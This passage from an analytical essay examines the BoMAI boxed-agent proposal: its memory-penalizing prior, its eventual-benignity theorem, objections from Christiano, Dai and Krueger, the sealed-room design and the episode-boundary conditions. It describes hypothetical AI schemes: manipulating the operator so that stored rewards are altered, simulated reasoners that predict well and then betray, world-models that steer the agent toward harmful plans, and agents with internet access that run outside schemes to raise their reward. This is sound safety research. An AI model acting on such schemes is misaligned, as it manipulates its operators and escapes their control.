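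The prior penalizes that extra length. For a machine with S internal states and a bounded tape of ℓ cells, Cohen and colleagues define

Space = ℓ + log₂ S,

starting weight ∝ β^Space ÷ (S² × N_S),

where N_S is the number of machines with S states and β is a constant between 0 and 1 that the designers choose. The logarithm is there because a machine can also store information in its internal states. Doubling the number of states provides as much extra storage as adding one cell, so either change raises Space by 1. Extra states also cost more than extra cells, because the weight is divided by S² × N_S as well.

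If two machines have the same number of states, each extra cell multiplies the starting weight by β. The table shows how many times less likely the machine with the longer tape is at the start:

| β | 1 extra cell | 10 extra cells | 100 extra cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 2.9 | about 38,000 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 1,024 | about 10^30 |
| 1/10 | 10 | 10^10 | 10^100 |

An altered-memory hypothesis that needs 10 more cells than the intended one therefore starts 1,024 times less likely at β = 1/2, and 10 billion times less likely at β = 1/10. If it needed 10 fewer cells, it would start more likely by the same factors. Because the prior penalizes memory use rather than dangerous beliefs, it protects us only if the dangerous hypotheses need more memory than the intended one.

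Theorem 1 requires the prior to have finite entropy, and Cohen and colleagues prove that it does. Their proof makes a small mistake in assuming that the logarithm of N_S grows at most linearly with S. In the 2019 version, their own count is (c₁S)^(c₂S) for constants c₁ and c₂, and its logarithm grows faster than that. The entropy is still finite with the larger count because the penalty on internal states is strong enough to make the sum converge.

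### What makes a world-model benign?

Cohen and colleagues want to prove that BoMAI eventually plans with a world-model in which outside events can't affect the current rewards. This is hard to state precisely because a world-model is a program that outputs numbers, and it needn't contain anything recognizable as an operator, a door or an outside world. So they look for something in the real world that behaves exactly like the program's reward output, and then ask what causes that thing.

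In the BoMAI paper, a *real-world feature* is any quantity between 0 and 1 that depends on the state of the real world. It may be undefined at some moments, but it must have a value at least once between any two of BoMAI's actions. The reward the operator has just typed is an example.

A world-model *models* a feature if its rewards have the same probabilities as the feature would have in the real world, at every step and for every possible sequence of actions, including those BoMAI never takes. Maximizing reward in such a world-model is the same as maximizing the feature in the real world.

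A world-model is *benign* if it models a feature that doesn't depend on any outside event caused by the current episode's actions. The intended hypothesis is benign, because the typed reward depends only on the room and on what happened outside before the episode. The altered-memory hypothesis is supposed to be non-benign, because its reward depends on whether someone breaks in later. A world-model that doesn't model any feature also counts as non-benign. However, a world-model in which BoMAI earns reward by deceiving the operator inside the room is benign, because the definition covers only incentives to affect the outside world.

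As written, this definition has a loophole. If the current state of the room and the outside world determines what the memory will hold in a year, then a perfect forecast of that value is a function of the current state, so it qualifies as a feature. The forecast doesn't depend on any outside event caused by this episode, because no such event has happened yet. The altered-memory hypothesis models this forecast, so it would count as benign after all. The definition needs a rule that excludes such forecasts. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that making their framework mathematically precise would be an enormous project, and they rely on this being possible in principle. The rest of the argument makes sense only if "benign" has its intended meaning.

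Finally, a world-model is *ε-accurate on-policy* after a given episode if, when BoMAI follows its actual policy, the model's probability for any future event differs from the true probability by at most ε. With ε = 0.01, no such prediction is off by more than one percentage point, however far into the future it extends. Predictions about actions that BoMAI doesn't take can be wrong by any amount.

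### The assumption and the theorem

The proof compares BoMAI's world-models with μ, a world-model that gives the true probabilities for every possible action. It assumes that, for small enough ε, every world-model that is non-benign and ε-accurate on-policy uses more space than μ with probability 1 (the Space Requirements Assumption). The rationale is that any sufficiently accurate world-model must represent the room, and that representing outside events during the episode too takes more memory. The proof can be valid even if the assumption is false.

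Cohen and colleagues first prove a lemma that the probability that BoMAI eventually stops using world-models larger than μ tends to 1 as β tends to 0. All the larger world-models can be combined into a single hypothesis whose weight is the sum of theirs. If μ starts with more than 1,000 times this combined weight, a larger world-model can overtake μ only if the combined hypothesis has assigned the record more than 1,000 times the probability that μ assigned it. This is very unlikely, because μ's probabilities are the true ones. Hutter proved that the chance of its happening infinitely often is at most 1 in 1,000. Making β smaller increases μ's initial advantage without limit, so this chance tends to 0.

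Theorem 5 (Eventual Benignity) states that

as β → 0, P(from some episode on, BoMAI's most probable world-model is always benign) → 1.

The proof considers three events:

- **W:** from some episode on, the most probable world-model is always ε-accurate on-policy. By Hutter's convergence theorem, this has probability 1.
- **X:** every non-benign world-model that is ε-accurate on-policy uses more space than μ. By assumption, this also has probability 1.
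- **Y:** from some episode on, the most probable world-model never uses more space than μ. By the lemma, the probability of this tends to 1 as β tends to 0.

Suppose all three events occur, and consider any episode late enough for W and Y to have taken effect. If BoMAI's world-model in that episode were non-benign, W implies that it would be ε-accurate. X then implies that it would use more space than μ, which contradicts Y. The world-model must therefore be benign. The probability that the world-model is eventually benign is at least the probability that W, X and Y all occur. Since W and X are certain, this equals the probability of Y, which tends to 1.

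The proof of the lemma can give a stronger result than Cohen and colleagues claim. By Ville's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, there is at most a 1 in 1,000 chance that a false hypothesis *ever* gives the record 1,000 times the probability that the true one does. So if μ starts with more than 1,000 times the combined weight of all larger world-models, BoMAI has at least a 99.9% chance of never using any of them, even in its first episode. Any long wait for benignity then comes from W. Until BoMAI's predictions become accurate, it may plan with a non-benign world-model that is small and wrong.

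### No date and no certainty

Cohen and colleagues describe BoMAI as "probably asymptotically unambitious", given a sufficiently extreme penalty on space. Both adverbs matter.

"Probably" is there because the theorem doesn't guarantee benignity at any fixed β. A larger world-model's early predictions may come true by luck. Suppose it needs 8 more cells than μ, and its predictions differ from μ's on ten events, each with a true probability of 50%. It gives each of them a probability of 90%. There is a 1 in 1,024 chance that all ten happen, in which case its weight relative to μ's rises by a factor of 1.8^10, or about 357. At β = 1/2, it started with 1/256 of μ's weight, so it overtakes μ and stays ahead for as long as the two make the same predictions. At β = 1/10, it started with one hundred-millionth of μ's weight, so it remains far behind. A longer run of lucky predictions could still put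 it ahead, so a smaller β reduces the risk without eliminating it.

The β needed for a particular level of confidence may be extremely small. For the proof to give 99.9% confidence, μ must start with 1,000 times the combined weight of all larger world-models. But μ is only one of N_S machines with S states, and their weight is divided among them. Some larger world-models have very few states and long tapes, so their weight is divided among fewer machines. This forces β below 1/(1,000 × S² × N_S). If N_S were 2^1000, which corresponds to a description of about 125 characters of text, β would have to be below about 10^−304. A description of the real world would be much longer. A larger β might still work in practice, but the proof wouldn't show that, and the designers couldn't calculate the required value without knowing how complex μ is.

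"Asymptotically" means that the agent becomes benign at some unspecified episode, i₀. This episode depends on β and on the course of events, so it can differ between runs. The theorem sets no upper limit on i₀, which could be 10 or 10^100. It also doesn't provide a way for the operators to recognize that i₀ has passed.

A smaller β increases the designers' confidence in eventual benignity, but it also weakens the guarantee on how soon BoMAI's predictions become accurate. The penalty on space applies to the true world-model, μ, too, so a smaller β lowers its starting weight. Poland and Hutter's bound on the errors of a single best hypothesis is inversely proportional to that weight. If μ has a Space of 1,000, reducing β from 1/2 to 1/10 raises the bound by a factor of roughly 10^698, though BoMAI might learn much faster than this upper bound implies.

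The theorem doesn't cover BoMAI's behavior before i₀. A commenter on the 2019 post observed that the result was compatible with a malicious world-model causing trouble any finite number of times, and even one such episode could be a catastrophe. The theorem also assumes that nobody tampers with the computer that runs BoMAI. Cohen and colleagues note that all results in computer science make this assumption, but here it rules out the tampering that the altered-memory hypothesis would lead BoMAI to seek.

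### Is the memory construction necessary?

Christiano argued in the comments on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* that a result about the limit shouldn't need any special treatment of memory. He was responding to an earlier construction with the same purpose, in which the operator had a fixed probability of having to take a drug when leaving that erased all memory of the episode. The altered-memory hypothesis would have to simulate the following year without information about whether the operator would remember anything. Each wrong prediction would require repeating some of the computation, which would count against the hypothesis because the prior penalized computation time instead of space.

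The theorem in that version was stronger in one respect, since Cohen and colleagues claimed that benignity would eventually hold with probability 1 for every sufficiently small β. But the proof needed three assumptions besides Prior Support, including one about which programs have short descriptions in English. The later version replaces these with the Space Requirements Assumption and no longer needs the drug. Christiano's objection applies to both versions.

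His argument is that a world-model loses weight, on average, whenever its predictions differ from the truth. BoMAI tries to have its memory altered only if its world-model predicts more reward than the operator will type, so each attempt tests that world-model. After finitely many failures, its weight drops below that of the intended world-model. If BoMAI never makes an attempt, the two may stay tied forever, but then the false one does no harm.

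In the earlier example, the altered-memory hypothesis gives a 90% chance that the stored reward will be 1. BoMAI sends the persuasive message, and the operator types 0.7. The intended hypothesis predicted this with certainty, while the altered-memory hypothesis gave it a 10% probability, so the altered-memory hypothesis loses weight relative to the intended one by a factor of 10. Even if it started with 1,000 times the weight of the intended hypothesis, it would have less weight after four such attempts. But the operator has already read the message when the first 0.7 arrives, and may go on to arrange the break-in.

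Cohen accepted the logic but said he had wanted a proof that didn't rely on dangerous behavior along the way. He described Christiano's alternative as trial and error applied to unsafe policies. In his own proof, BoMAI's predictions about untried actions become benign without anyone having to test them. Cohen added that the mentor could control the first E episodes, with E large enough that BoMAI would reject every altered-memory hypothesis before acting for itself.

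Christiano replied that Cohen was aiming for something stronger than his theorem established. He thought the theorem probably didn't need the memory construction and doubted that the construction achieved the stronger aim. Other hypotheses could cause similar trouble, and the proof ruled them out only once their predictions failed.

Christiano is right about behavior in the limit. Theorem 3 already implies that BoMAI's predictions about its own plans become accurate, so it can't keep making attempts that it expects to have a substantial chance of success. Theorem 5 is instead about the world-model that BoMAI uses. Without the memory construction, BoMAI could plan with the altered-memory hypothesis forever and behave well only because it saw no feasible way to alter the memory. If a new operator with access to the hardware arrived in episode 1,000,000, BoMAI might try to alter it. Under Theorem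 5, a BoMAI that had passed i₀ would have no reason to try.

Christiano's argument also requires that the failed attempts be recorded accurately. If an intruder changed the stored 0.7 to 1, BoMAI would later read a history that matched the altered-memory hypothesis, and Bayes' rule would increase that hypothesis's weight. The assumption that nobody tampers with the computer rules this out, as it does in Cohen's proof. Christiano acknowledged that asymptotic arguments like these assume nothing goes irreversibly wrong at any finite time.

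Cohen's construction improves on trial and error for hypotheses accurate about everything BoMAI does and wrong only about untried actions. If such hypotheses need more space than μ, a sufficiently small β will probably keep BoMAI from ever using them. For inaccurate hypotheses, his proof still relies on event W, which means waiting for their predictions to fail. Some of those failures could happen because BoMAI acts on a false belief that the outside world can raise its reward.

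Cohen recognized that such a period might exist even if the mentor handled the early episodes, but argued that BoMAI would then "be confused to be dangerous", like a self-driving car. He couldn't think of a world-model that might plausibly be both dangerous and the most probable one during this period, but he didn't put much weight on that because it had taken him months to notice the altered-memory hypothesis.

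## Is the theorem's assumption about memory believable, and what happens before the limit?

Theorem 5 assumes that an accurate but non-benign world-model needs more memory during an episode than μ, the world-model that is right about every possible action (the Space Requirements Assumption). Cohen and colleagues don't prove this. They give an intuition and a small amount of data, and invite others to derive the assumption from something more basic.

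### Why the outside world should take up memory

Suppose it takes 1 million cells of memory to simulate the room, and 10 million more to simulate enough of the outside world to tell whether a break-in would succeed. During an episode, the intended hypothesis has to simulate only the room, so a bounded tape of 1 million cells is enough. The altered-memory hypothesis has to simulate the outside world too, which takes 11 million cells in total. Cohen and colleagues argue that a fixed amount of memory is always enough for the room, because its contents can be in only a limited number of configurations.

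The assumption covers only world-models that are ε-accurate over the entire future, so a world-model that saves memory by simulating the room only roughly doesn't threaten it. Suppose a world-model gives a 51% chance to an event that happens in 50% of episodes. The error would be hard to detect in ten episodes but certain to show up in an endless series, so this world-model isn't ε-accurate for any small ε.

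A better way for a rival model to save memory is to leave out the effects of untried actions. μ has to be right about every message that BoMAI could print, including those it never will. Suppose some strange messages would set off a train of thought in the operator that takes 50,000 extra cells to simulate. μ's bounded tape must be long enough to include those cells. A rival that predicts zero reward for those messages doesn't need the extra cells, and it stays accurate on-policy as long as neither BoMAI nor the mentor prints one. If a crude forecast of outside events fits into 50,000 cells, the rival can be non-benign without using more memory than μ, and the assumption is false. Cohen and colleagues don't compare the memory saved this way with the memory such a forecast needs.

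### Evidence from ten small environments

The data come from OpenAI Gym, a collection of standard test problems for reinforcement learning. In September 2019, Cohen and colleagues looked through its public leaderboard for neural networks that performed above the median. They measured each environment's size by the number of dimensions in its state, and each network's memory by the number of units in its widest hidden layer. For each environment, they kept the narrowest network that qualified. They left out environments in which the agent sees raw pixels, because the number of pixels says little about the size of the world behind them. Ten environments remained:

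| Environment | State dimensions | Width of narrowest network |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car (continuous) | 2 | 20 |
| Pendulum | 3 | 8 |
| CartPole | 4 | 24 |
| Acrobot | 6 | 64 |
| Lunar Lander | 8 | 64 |
| Lunar Lander (continuous) | 8 | 128 |
| Walker2d | 11 | 64 |
| Ant | 11 | 110 |
| Bipedal Walker | 24 | 400 |
| Bipedal Walker Hardcore | 24 | 1,600 |

Environments with more state dimensions tend to have wider networks. The rank correlation between the two columns is about 0.9, where 1 would mean the same order in both. But the trend comes mostly from the ends of the table. Between 6 and 11 dimensions, the widths are 64, 64, 128, 64 and 110, with no clear direction. The two bipedal walkers have the same number of dimensions, but one network is four times as wide as the other, presumably because the tasks differ in difficulty.

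Width is also a loose proxy for a world-model's memory. These networks choose actions, and a network can balance a pole without being able to predict much about it. The programmers also had no reason to look for the narrowest network that would work, so the narrowest entry on a leaderboard may reflect what people usually try more than what the environment requires.

Cohen and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and say its main purpose is to show that the assumption can be tested. They suggest comparing an environment with a larger one that contains it, since the assumption concerns a room and the same room plus an outside world. They had found no data of that kind. Even a result that supported the assumption would not rule out saving memory on untried actions, because these comparisons involve only agents that do their tasks well.

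### How the penalty moved from time to memory

The first draft of BoMAI, which Cohen presented in *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, penalized computing time during the episode instead of memory, and relied on the memory-erasing drug. It also favored world-models with short descriptions, measured by the length of the shortest program that could write out the world-model. It did not penalize the time this program took to run.

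Christiano found a way around the time penalty. Suppose simulating the room takes at least 10^15 steps per episode, and each step multiplies a world-model's weight by 0.999. The intended hypothesis then starts with its weight divided by about e^(10^12), a number with more than 400 billion digits. A rival could precompute its predictions for the first N episodes, for every possible sequence of actions, and store them in a lookup table. The table would be enormous, but the program that writes it would be short, because it needs only the laws of physics, an instruction to make the table, and N. During an episode, the rival would only have to look up the answer.

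The rival's only penalty for this is a longer description. If N is 10^100, the extra length is a few dozen bits, which is trivial next to the time penalty it avoids. By Christiano's estimate, the intended hypothesis wins only once N is too large for any program of about 10^12 bits to write down. The largest number a program of a given length can print is called a busy beaver number, and these numbers eventually outgrow every function a computer can calculate. Until N is that large, the altered-memory hypothesis can use a lookup table too, so its extra computation adds almost no penalty.

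Christiano's objection didn't invalidate the theorem, because even a busy beaver number of episodes is finite. Cohen replied that he had thought about precomputation but didn't recall noticing how bad the problem was before the limit. The objection shows how little we can learn about a real agent from an asymptotic theorem. The draft's proof of eventual safety was valid, but the penalty meant to provide that safety would have had no effect for longer than anyone could calculate.

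In May 2019, Cohen changed the prior to count the states of the machine instead of the length of the program that describes it, so the prior would penalize a world-model for using a giant lookup table. In February 2020, he announced a version that replaced the time penalty with the memory penalty and dropped the drug. He called the new prior "totally different, and much better".

The new prior deals with Christiano's table well. A machine can keep the table in its internal states or on its bounded tape, and the 2021 version penalizes both. But a non-benign world-model may not need an answer for every sequence of actions. Between episodes, it has unlimited time and memory. It could simulate the following year once for each of 1,000 frames of mind in which the operator might leave the room, and record whether someone alters the reward. That takes 1,000 cells on the bounded tape. During the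 episode, the world-model would simulate the room, determine which frame of mind the operator ends up in, and look up the result.

This shortcut still uses more memory than the intended hypothesis, so it is consistent with the assumption. At β = 1/2, an extra 1,000 cells would make the rival about 10^301 times less likely at the start. But the margin is now 1,000 cells, rather than the 10 million expected from the simple intuition. In the earlier example, ignoring strange messages saved 50,000 cells, which is more than the table would use. The rival would then use less memory than μ, and a smaller β would make it more likely at the start relative to μ.

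### Simulated reasoners

Wei Dai raised the objection that earned the largest of the prizes Cohen had offered for comments on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*. Dai suggested that the most probable world-model might contain an intelligent being that predicts well in order to gain influence. The scenario sounds far-fetched, but BoMAI's list of hypotheses includes every program of the right form, and some of them simulate whole universes. It could happen as follows:

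1. A short program simulates a simple universe, such as a randomized version of Conway's Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid switch on and off by fixed rules. Intelligent life evolves there.
2. The inhabitants realize that part of their universe serves as an output, and that someone elsewhere may be using it to make predictions.
3. They predict that other world as accurately as they can, so Bayes' rule increases the weight of the program that contains them.
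4. When their program has become the most probable one, they change their predictions so that BoMAI prints something that manipulates the operator.

The inhabitants cannot directly see BoMAI's world. Cohen suggested that they would act as though the observations they had output so far were correct, because their choices matter only in that case. Another commenter asked how BoMAI would avoid running simulations that contain a lot of suffering. Cohen answered that it wouldn't unless this feature were added.

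According to Christiano, such a program could beat one that simply predicts well because the honest predictor may need a longer description. Suppose the laws of physics take n bits to write down, while a fast and accurate approximation of how people behave takes N bits, with N much larger than n. An honest program has to contain all N bits, but a program that contains a reasoner can leave it to discover the laws of physics and then derive the approximation. Dai compared this to programming a robot, stranded on a planet without technology, to reach another star. The shortest program that succeeds is probably a general intelligence with some reason to go there, because a list of solutions to every problem on the way would be much longer.

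One of Cohen's replies was that the time penalty would favor the prediction method on its own over the reasoners' program, which is slower because it has to simulate the reasoners as well as run the method they come up with. Cohen was 75% confident that simulating the evolution of life would slow a program down egregiously. Dai answered that the method on its own might have a much longer description, and that a mild time penalty wouldn't make up for this.

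Cohen also argued that "do science" must have a shorter description than "do science, then betray the people relying on you". This assumes that betrayal needs a separate instruction, but Christiano and Dai had in mind a reasoner that does science because it has a goal and would turn to betrayal without being told to. To answer them, Cohen needs a short program that does good science without any goal of that kind. He thought one probably existed, since many powerful algorithms are simple. Christiano asked for a concrete example that a goal-directed reasoner wouldn't beat on speed or simplicity, and Cohen didn't have a complete algorithm.

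Cohen thought that BoMAI's use of a single world-model also helps. If an agent used a weighted average of world-models, he thought, many such programs with a combined weight of 1/10 or even 1/50 could take over our world, whereas for BoMAI one of them has to rank first on its own. Christiano doubted that this made much difference, because he expected that for most possible laws of physics, the simplest accurate program would contain a reasoner. Cohen estimated a chance of perhaps 1 in 5 that such reasoners would dominate the first draft's prior, which he conceded was very high for practical purposes.

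Cohen's argument about slowness no longer applies, because the new prior doesn't penalize time. The memory penalty is a poor substitute, because a program can simulate a civilization on the unlimited tape between episodes, for any length of time. Before the next episode begins, the inhabitants can write a compact predictor onto the bounded tape. The penalty then applies to the predictor's memory but not to the memory used to simulate the civilization. The inhabitants would also have a strong reason to make the predictor as small as possible, since a smaller one increases their program's weight.

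Christiano mentioned that penalizing the size of the finished predictor, written out as a circuit, might work, though he considered the question open. The penalty would be the same however short the program that generated the predictor, so reasoners would have no advantage from being a compact way to produce a good one. BoMAI's prior doesn't do this, because it also gives more weight to machines with fewer states, and these machines can construct their predictors between episodes.

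### Steering without a false prediction

Step 4 of the reasoners' plan seems to have a weakness. If they make a false prediction about something BoMAI then does, their program loses weight, so they can't deceive BoMAI forever. But a commenter on the 2019 post described a world-model that could steer BoMAI without ever losing weight this way. It is accurate about anything the mentor might do and about one other plan that it has picked out for BoMAI, and it predicts a reward of zero for everything else.

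Suppose the mentor would earn 70 in an episode, an honest plan would earn 90, and a plan that manipulates the operator into doing something harmful after leaving would earn 75. The world-model predicts 0 for the honest plan but is right about the other two. BoMAI follows the manipulative plan and receives 75, as predicted. It never tries the honest plan, so it never discovers the error. The world-model loses no weight, and BoMAI does better than its mentor, so Theorems 1 to 4 all hold.

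Cohen replied that if such a world-model accounts for a plan's effects on the outside world when selecting it, it needs extra computation, and the assumption rules it out. If it doesn't account for those effects, it can't aim at any particular one, so it is benign. Cohen made this argument when the prior still penalized time. Under the later prior, the world-model can select the plan between episodes, when computation isn't penalized. A fixed plan of 100 yes-or-no choices then takes up only 100 cells during the episode, and predicting zero for most other actions may save more cells than that.

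Another problem is that this world-model is benign under the definition as written. The favored plan is already settled when the episode begins, so the predicted reward depends on whether BoMAI follows the plan and on what the operator types, both of which happen inside the room. Theorem 5 therefore doesn't rule out BoMAI using this world-model forever. Cohen and colleagues could change the definition to exclude world-models that choose a plan for its outside effects, but the Space Requirements Assumption would then have to hold for those world-models too. That is much harder to believe than the original claim about simulating a room and a world at the same time.

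### Forecasts in the operator's head

The AI researcher David Krueger raised a simpler objection. To predict what the operator will type, a world-model has to predict what the operator is thinking, and people think about the future. An operator deciding how to score a research proposal, for example, imagines what will happen when somebody tries it. A simulation of the room therefore already contains a forecast of outside events. Krueger added that it might be easier for an approximate world-model to simulate the outside world itself than to simulate the operator's picture of it.

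Cohen agreed that a world-model could reuse the operator's forecast when calculating the real future. But he thought this would save only part of the work, because predicting later episodes accurately requires tracking all the outside events that affect them, and the operator won't have imagined them all.

That reply is weaker now that the penalty is on memory. A world-model can calculate the real future between episodes as accurately as needed. It needs the operator's forecast only to determine whether the stored reward will change, and this forecast can be arbitrarily crude, because nobody has ever altered the memory and so the forecast has never been tested. Suppose BoMAI's message persuades the operator to ask a technician to change the record. The simulation of the operator's mind already contains this plan. A world-model that outputs a reward of 1 whenever it finds such a plan needs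 some extra instructions, but it doesn't need to simulate the technician.

The extra instructions do lower a machine's prior weight, since the prior favors machines with fewer states. This might be enough to keep the intended hypothesis ahead, but the reason would be its simplicity, while the theorem's argument is about memory.

### What BoMAI learns first

Even if the assumption is true, BoMAI will use many other world-models before it reaches one that the theorem covers. The prior penalizes a world-model's memory only once, while each accurate prediction adds to its weight. At β = 1/2, a world-model with 1,000 extra cells starts 2^1000 times less likely than a smaller one with the same number of states. If the larger one assigns twice as much probability to the replies in each episode, it catches up after 1,000 episodes. BoMAI will therefore tend to move from small, crude world-models to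 larger, more accurate ones.

Dai noticed the same pattern under the time penalty and asked whether any value of β would make BoMAI both safe and intelligent enough to be useful. Designers couldn't find the value by trial and error, because one error might be fatal. Cohen proposed starting with a very severe penalty, under which BoMAI would at first treat the replies as random noise and be harmless. Once BoMAI had seen enough replies, the designers would exclude world-models that used fewer than a certain number of computing steps per episode. They would raise this minimum every episode until BoMAI performed as well as a person. Cohen thought this would be safe if each increase was small enough, but he said he needed to think about it more carefully.

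Cohen and colleagues also argue informally that BoMAI is safe before the limit. They say its eventual unambitiousness is no accident and suggests that "everything is conspiring to make the agent unambitious" throughout its lifetime. They argue that BoMAI will soon learn that it gets no more reward in an episode once the door opens early, and that the mentor's episodes could teach it this repeatedly. Because BoMAI never observes the outside world directly, they expect it to learn about the door long before it knows enough to make elaborate plans involving the outside world.

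The first part of this argument is sound. If the operator leaves the room in 20 of the mentor's episodes, each time with 40 steps remaining, BoMAI sees 800 rewards of zero after the door opens. A world-model that gave each of them only a 50% chance would lose weight by a factor of 2^800 compared with one that predicted them all. So a naive belief that leaving the room brings more reward wouldn't last long.

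However, the altered-memory hypothesis predicts those zeros too, so the drill can't shift any weight from it to the intended hypothesis. Cohen and colleagues write that an agent will be unambitious if it believes "no more reward" comes after the door opens. That is true only if the agent also believes that rewards already given can't be changed later, and the drill doesn't teach this. Simulated reasoners could also easily predict the zeros.

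The expected order of learning is also doubtful. BoMAI doesn't see the outside world, but it reads what its operators type. If they give it enough data to propose cancer treatments, they will probably also tell it a good deal about hospitals, companies and the people who work in them. A practical successor built on a language model would start its first episode with extensive knowledge of the world, but would still have to learn how its rewards worked.

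Cohen suspects that BoMAI would always be unambitious, and says the title includes "asymptotically" only because that is what he could prove. Dai objected that it would be misleading to say everything combined to make BoMAI safe if simulated reasoners could control it before the limit. Cohen agreed that this would be misleading, but he didn't expect them to gain control, because their program would be slower than an honest one. The later design doesn't penalize slowness.

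## Can the confinement and the episode boundary be made to hold?

The arguments for BoMAI's safety assume that nothing it does can change its reward through the outside world before the episode ends. In the comments on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, one reader pointed out that a sealed room is a requirement the builders have to meet, so the theorists can't simply assume it. In an appendix to the 2019 paper, Cohen and colleagues outline a room that is supposed to meet this requirement.

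### The room

The operator sits in a glass box. A near-vacuum surrounds the glass, followed by a concrete box, another near-vacuum, and a second concrete box with a Faraday cage, a conducting enclosure that blocks electromagnetic signals. Each layer has an airtight door. The computer is built into the inner concrete wall, so the operator can see the screen through the glass but can't reach the hardware. Its operating system is formally verified, meaning there is a mathematical proof that the code meets its specification. The operator types by blocking laser beams that cross the glass box, and ends the episode by blocking a separate beam.

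Pressure sensors monitor both near-vacuums. If the pressure in either one rises during an episode, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the installation with the operator inside. Cohen and colleagues consider this risk much smaller than the occupational hazards of a coal miner or an astronaut. When the operator ends the episode normally, the system disarms the explosives, lets air into the gaps and unlocks the doors. Cohen and colleagues call the design elaborate but well within the budget of a nation or a large company.

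The design rests on three physical assumptions:

1. Information can travel through space only as matter waves (such as sound), packets of matter, light or gravitational waves.
2. The operator can't start a nuclear reaction using only a human body and clothes.
3. The operator can't control the emission of any massive particles that pass through glass.

Cohen and colleagues argue that, under these assumptions, builders can keep the information the operator sends out during an episode below a chosen limit of X bits. The second assumption caps the energy the operator can use to send a signal. The near-vacuums carry almost no sound, and the cage blocks light at the relevant frequencies. Unless the room is in orbit, at least one solid support has to cross the gaps, and it must damp vibrations and add enough random noise to mask whatever is left. They suggest a strategy for the damping but don't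 work out the engineering, so a builder would still have to design the room.

A limit of X bits allows the outside world to distinguish at most 2^X messages, which is 1,024 when X is 10. In the causal influence diagram for BoMAI, no arrow runs from the room to the outside world during an episode, which corresponds to X = 0. The physical argument shows only that X is small, so the diagram assumes slightly tighter confinement than the room provides. A small leak gives BoMAI an incentive to affect the outside world only if the effect also returns soon enough to change a reward. Cohen and colleagues set no limit on incoming information. With X = 0 they wouldn't need one, because BoMAI has nothing to gain from outside events it can't influence. With a positive X, an inward limit would be a useful second safeguard.

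One commenter would not trust any such room with a superintelligent AI, because we can prove something impossible only under some model of physics, and the AI may understand physics better than we do. Cohen replied that we can still assign a probability to there being no other ways to send information, and that he considered this extremely likely for a person and a computer with limited energy. If scientists discovered another way, the owners would shut BoMAI down or change the room. This position is reasonable, but it means we can be only as confident in the confinement as we are in the physics.

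The assumptions also describe an operator with nothing but clothes. Cohen acknowledged that replacing the operator with his automated protein laboratory would make it more important that the room be impermeable. The laboratory would have to be inside the room, and its machinery and power supply would need their own analysis.

### What an episode boundary must do

Walls are not enough if rewards can change after the door opens. For the outside world to offer no reward, the episode boundary has to meet three conditions:

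1. Timing: all the rewards for an episode are final before any outside effect of the agent's actions can return.
2. Permanence: no later event changes a reward or removes it from the count.
3. Selection: nobody later chooses among agents, or among versions of one agent, in a way that favors effects beyond the episode.

BoMAI's door rule is meant to meet the timing condition. Debate, a proposal by Irving, Christiano and Amodei in which two AIs argue and a human judge picks the winner, has no such rule. Wei Dai asked whether it was safe in the same sense as BoMAI. Cohen said no, because either debater would gain by getting the judge to create another AI that took over the world, replaced the judge and declared that debater the winner. Even an hour-long debate has no effective boundary if the verdict can be delayed until after outside events.

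Rewards have to be permanent, which can be inconvenient. Suppose the operator gives a research proposal a reward of 0.9, and a laboratory later finds that the proposal is worthless. The 0.9 has to stand, because if the owners changed it to 0.1, BoMAI would have a reason to influence the laboratory's results. Cohen instead suggests that the operator learn from the failure, return to the room, and judge the next proposal more strictly.

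The selection condition matters more for a trained model, whose goals depend on which behavior training strengthened, than for BoMAI, whose code specifies what it maximizes. Suppose two versions of a chat model both earn an average reward of 0.8 per reply, and the developers keep the version whose users return more often the following week. The developers have then selected a model for effects that came days after its episodes ended, without changing any reward.

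*Scheming AIs* (2023) defines the "incentivized episode" as the period over which training actively punishes a model for failing to optimize. If training runs from January 1 to July 1, this period can't be longer than six months, because no update to the model could have responded to anything later. It may be much shorter. Its length depends on which consequences the updates respond to, so a developer can't shorten it just by calling each conversation an episode. The definition leaves open whether a model trained this way cares only about the incentivized episode.

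### A chat reply scored at once

An automated grader that scores a single reply within seconds nearly meets the timing condition. Nobody outside has read the reply by then, so it has had no chance to influence events that could affect the score. The permanence condition also holds if the developers use the score once and never regrade the reply.

The timing condition fails if the grader scores the conversation only after it ends. A user might ask for advice at 9:00, act on it, and report back at 17:00. The episode then includes eight hours of outside events, which the advice may have influenced.

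Selection is harder to rule out because developers rarely release the first version they train. Under a procedure proposed on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog in 2025, developers who saw signs of misalignment would find the approximate cause, rewind the fine-tuning as far as necessary and try again. They would repeat this until the system appeared well aligned, then release it under substantial monitoring.

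If the tests examine only what a model does within separate episodes, this procedure need not favor effects that extend across episodes. But if monitoring after release leads to another round of training, the developers are choosing between versions partly by their longer-term consequences. They would have good reason to, since the alternative is to keep a model they know is causing harm. Strictly following the selection condition would therefore rule out a sensible safety measure.

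### A day-long coding agent with internet access

In the earlier arithmetic, confinement made any outside scheme take at least as long as the episode. An agent that works for a day with internet access fails this timing condition, because it can send a message or start a program on another machine and get the result back in seconds.

Suppose the day has 1,440 one-minute steps and honest work gets a reward of 0.8 per step. An outside scheme takes two hours, during which the agent gets no reward, and then raises the reward to 1 per step. The day's total is 1,152 for honest work and 1,320 for the scheme. Any scheme that takes less than 4 hours and 48 minutes would beat honest work. If the agent instead gets a single score at the end of the day, the scheme only has to succeed before then.

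Developers can do better during training. AI Engineer's account of a 2025 talk describes how Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trains its coding agent. The agent can read and edit files, search the codebase and run terminal commands. During training, it makes several attempts at the same request, each starting from the same initial state. If every attempt gets a fresh copy of the machine, changes made in one can't affect the reward of another. Closing off the network and putting the grader on a machine the agent can't reach would bring this setup much closer to BoMAI's room.

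The same account shows why developers don't keep the training environment small and closed. Cursor tries to reproduce the choices the agent faces in real use as closely as possible, because an agent trained on something different may do worse when customers use it. In real use, codebases outlast the conversation. One agent's edits remain when the next agent starts work, so an action in one episode can affect the tests that determine a reward in another. This breaks none of the three conditions if each agent's reward covers only its own task and is final before the next agent starts. A shared score for the whole project would break the timing condition.

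An agent can remember earlier episodes and still be myopic, as BoMAI is, so the notes that many assistants keep between conversations don't rule out myopia. But notes do give an agent an easy way to influence its successors, which makes it more important that neither the rewards nor the developers' choice of versions favors such influence.

### A model trained continually on deployment data

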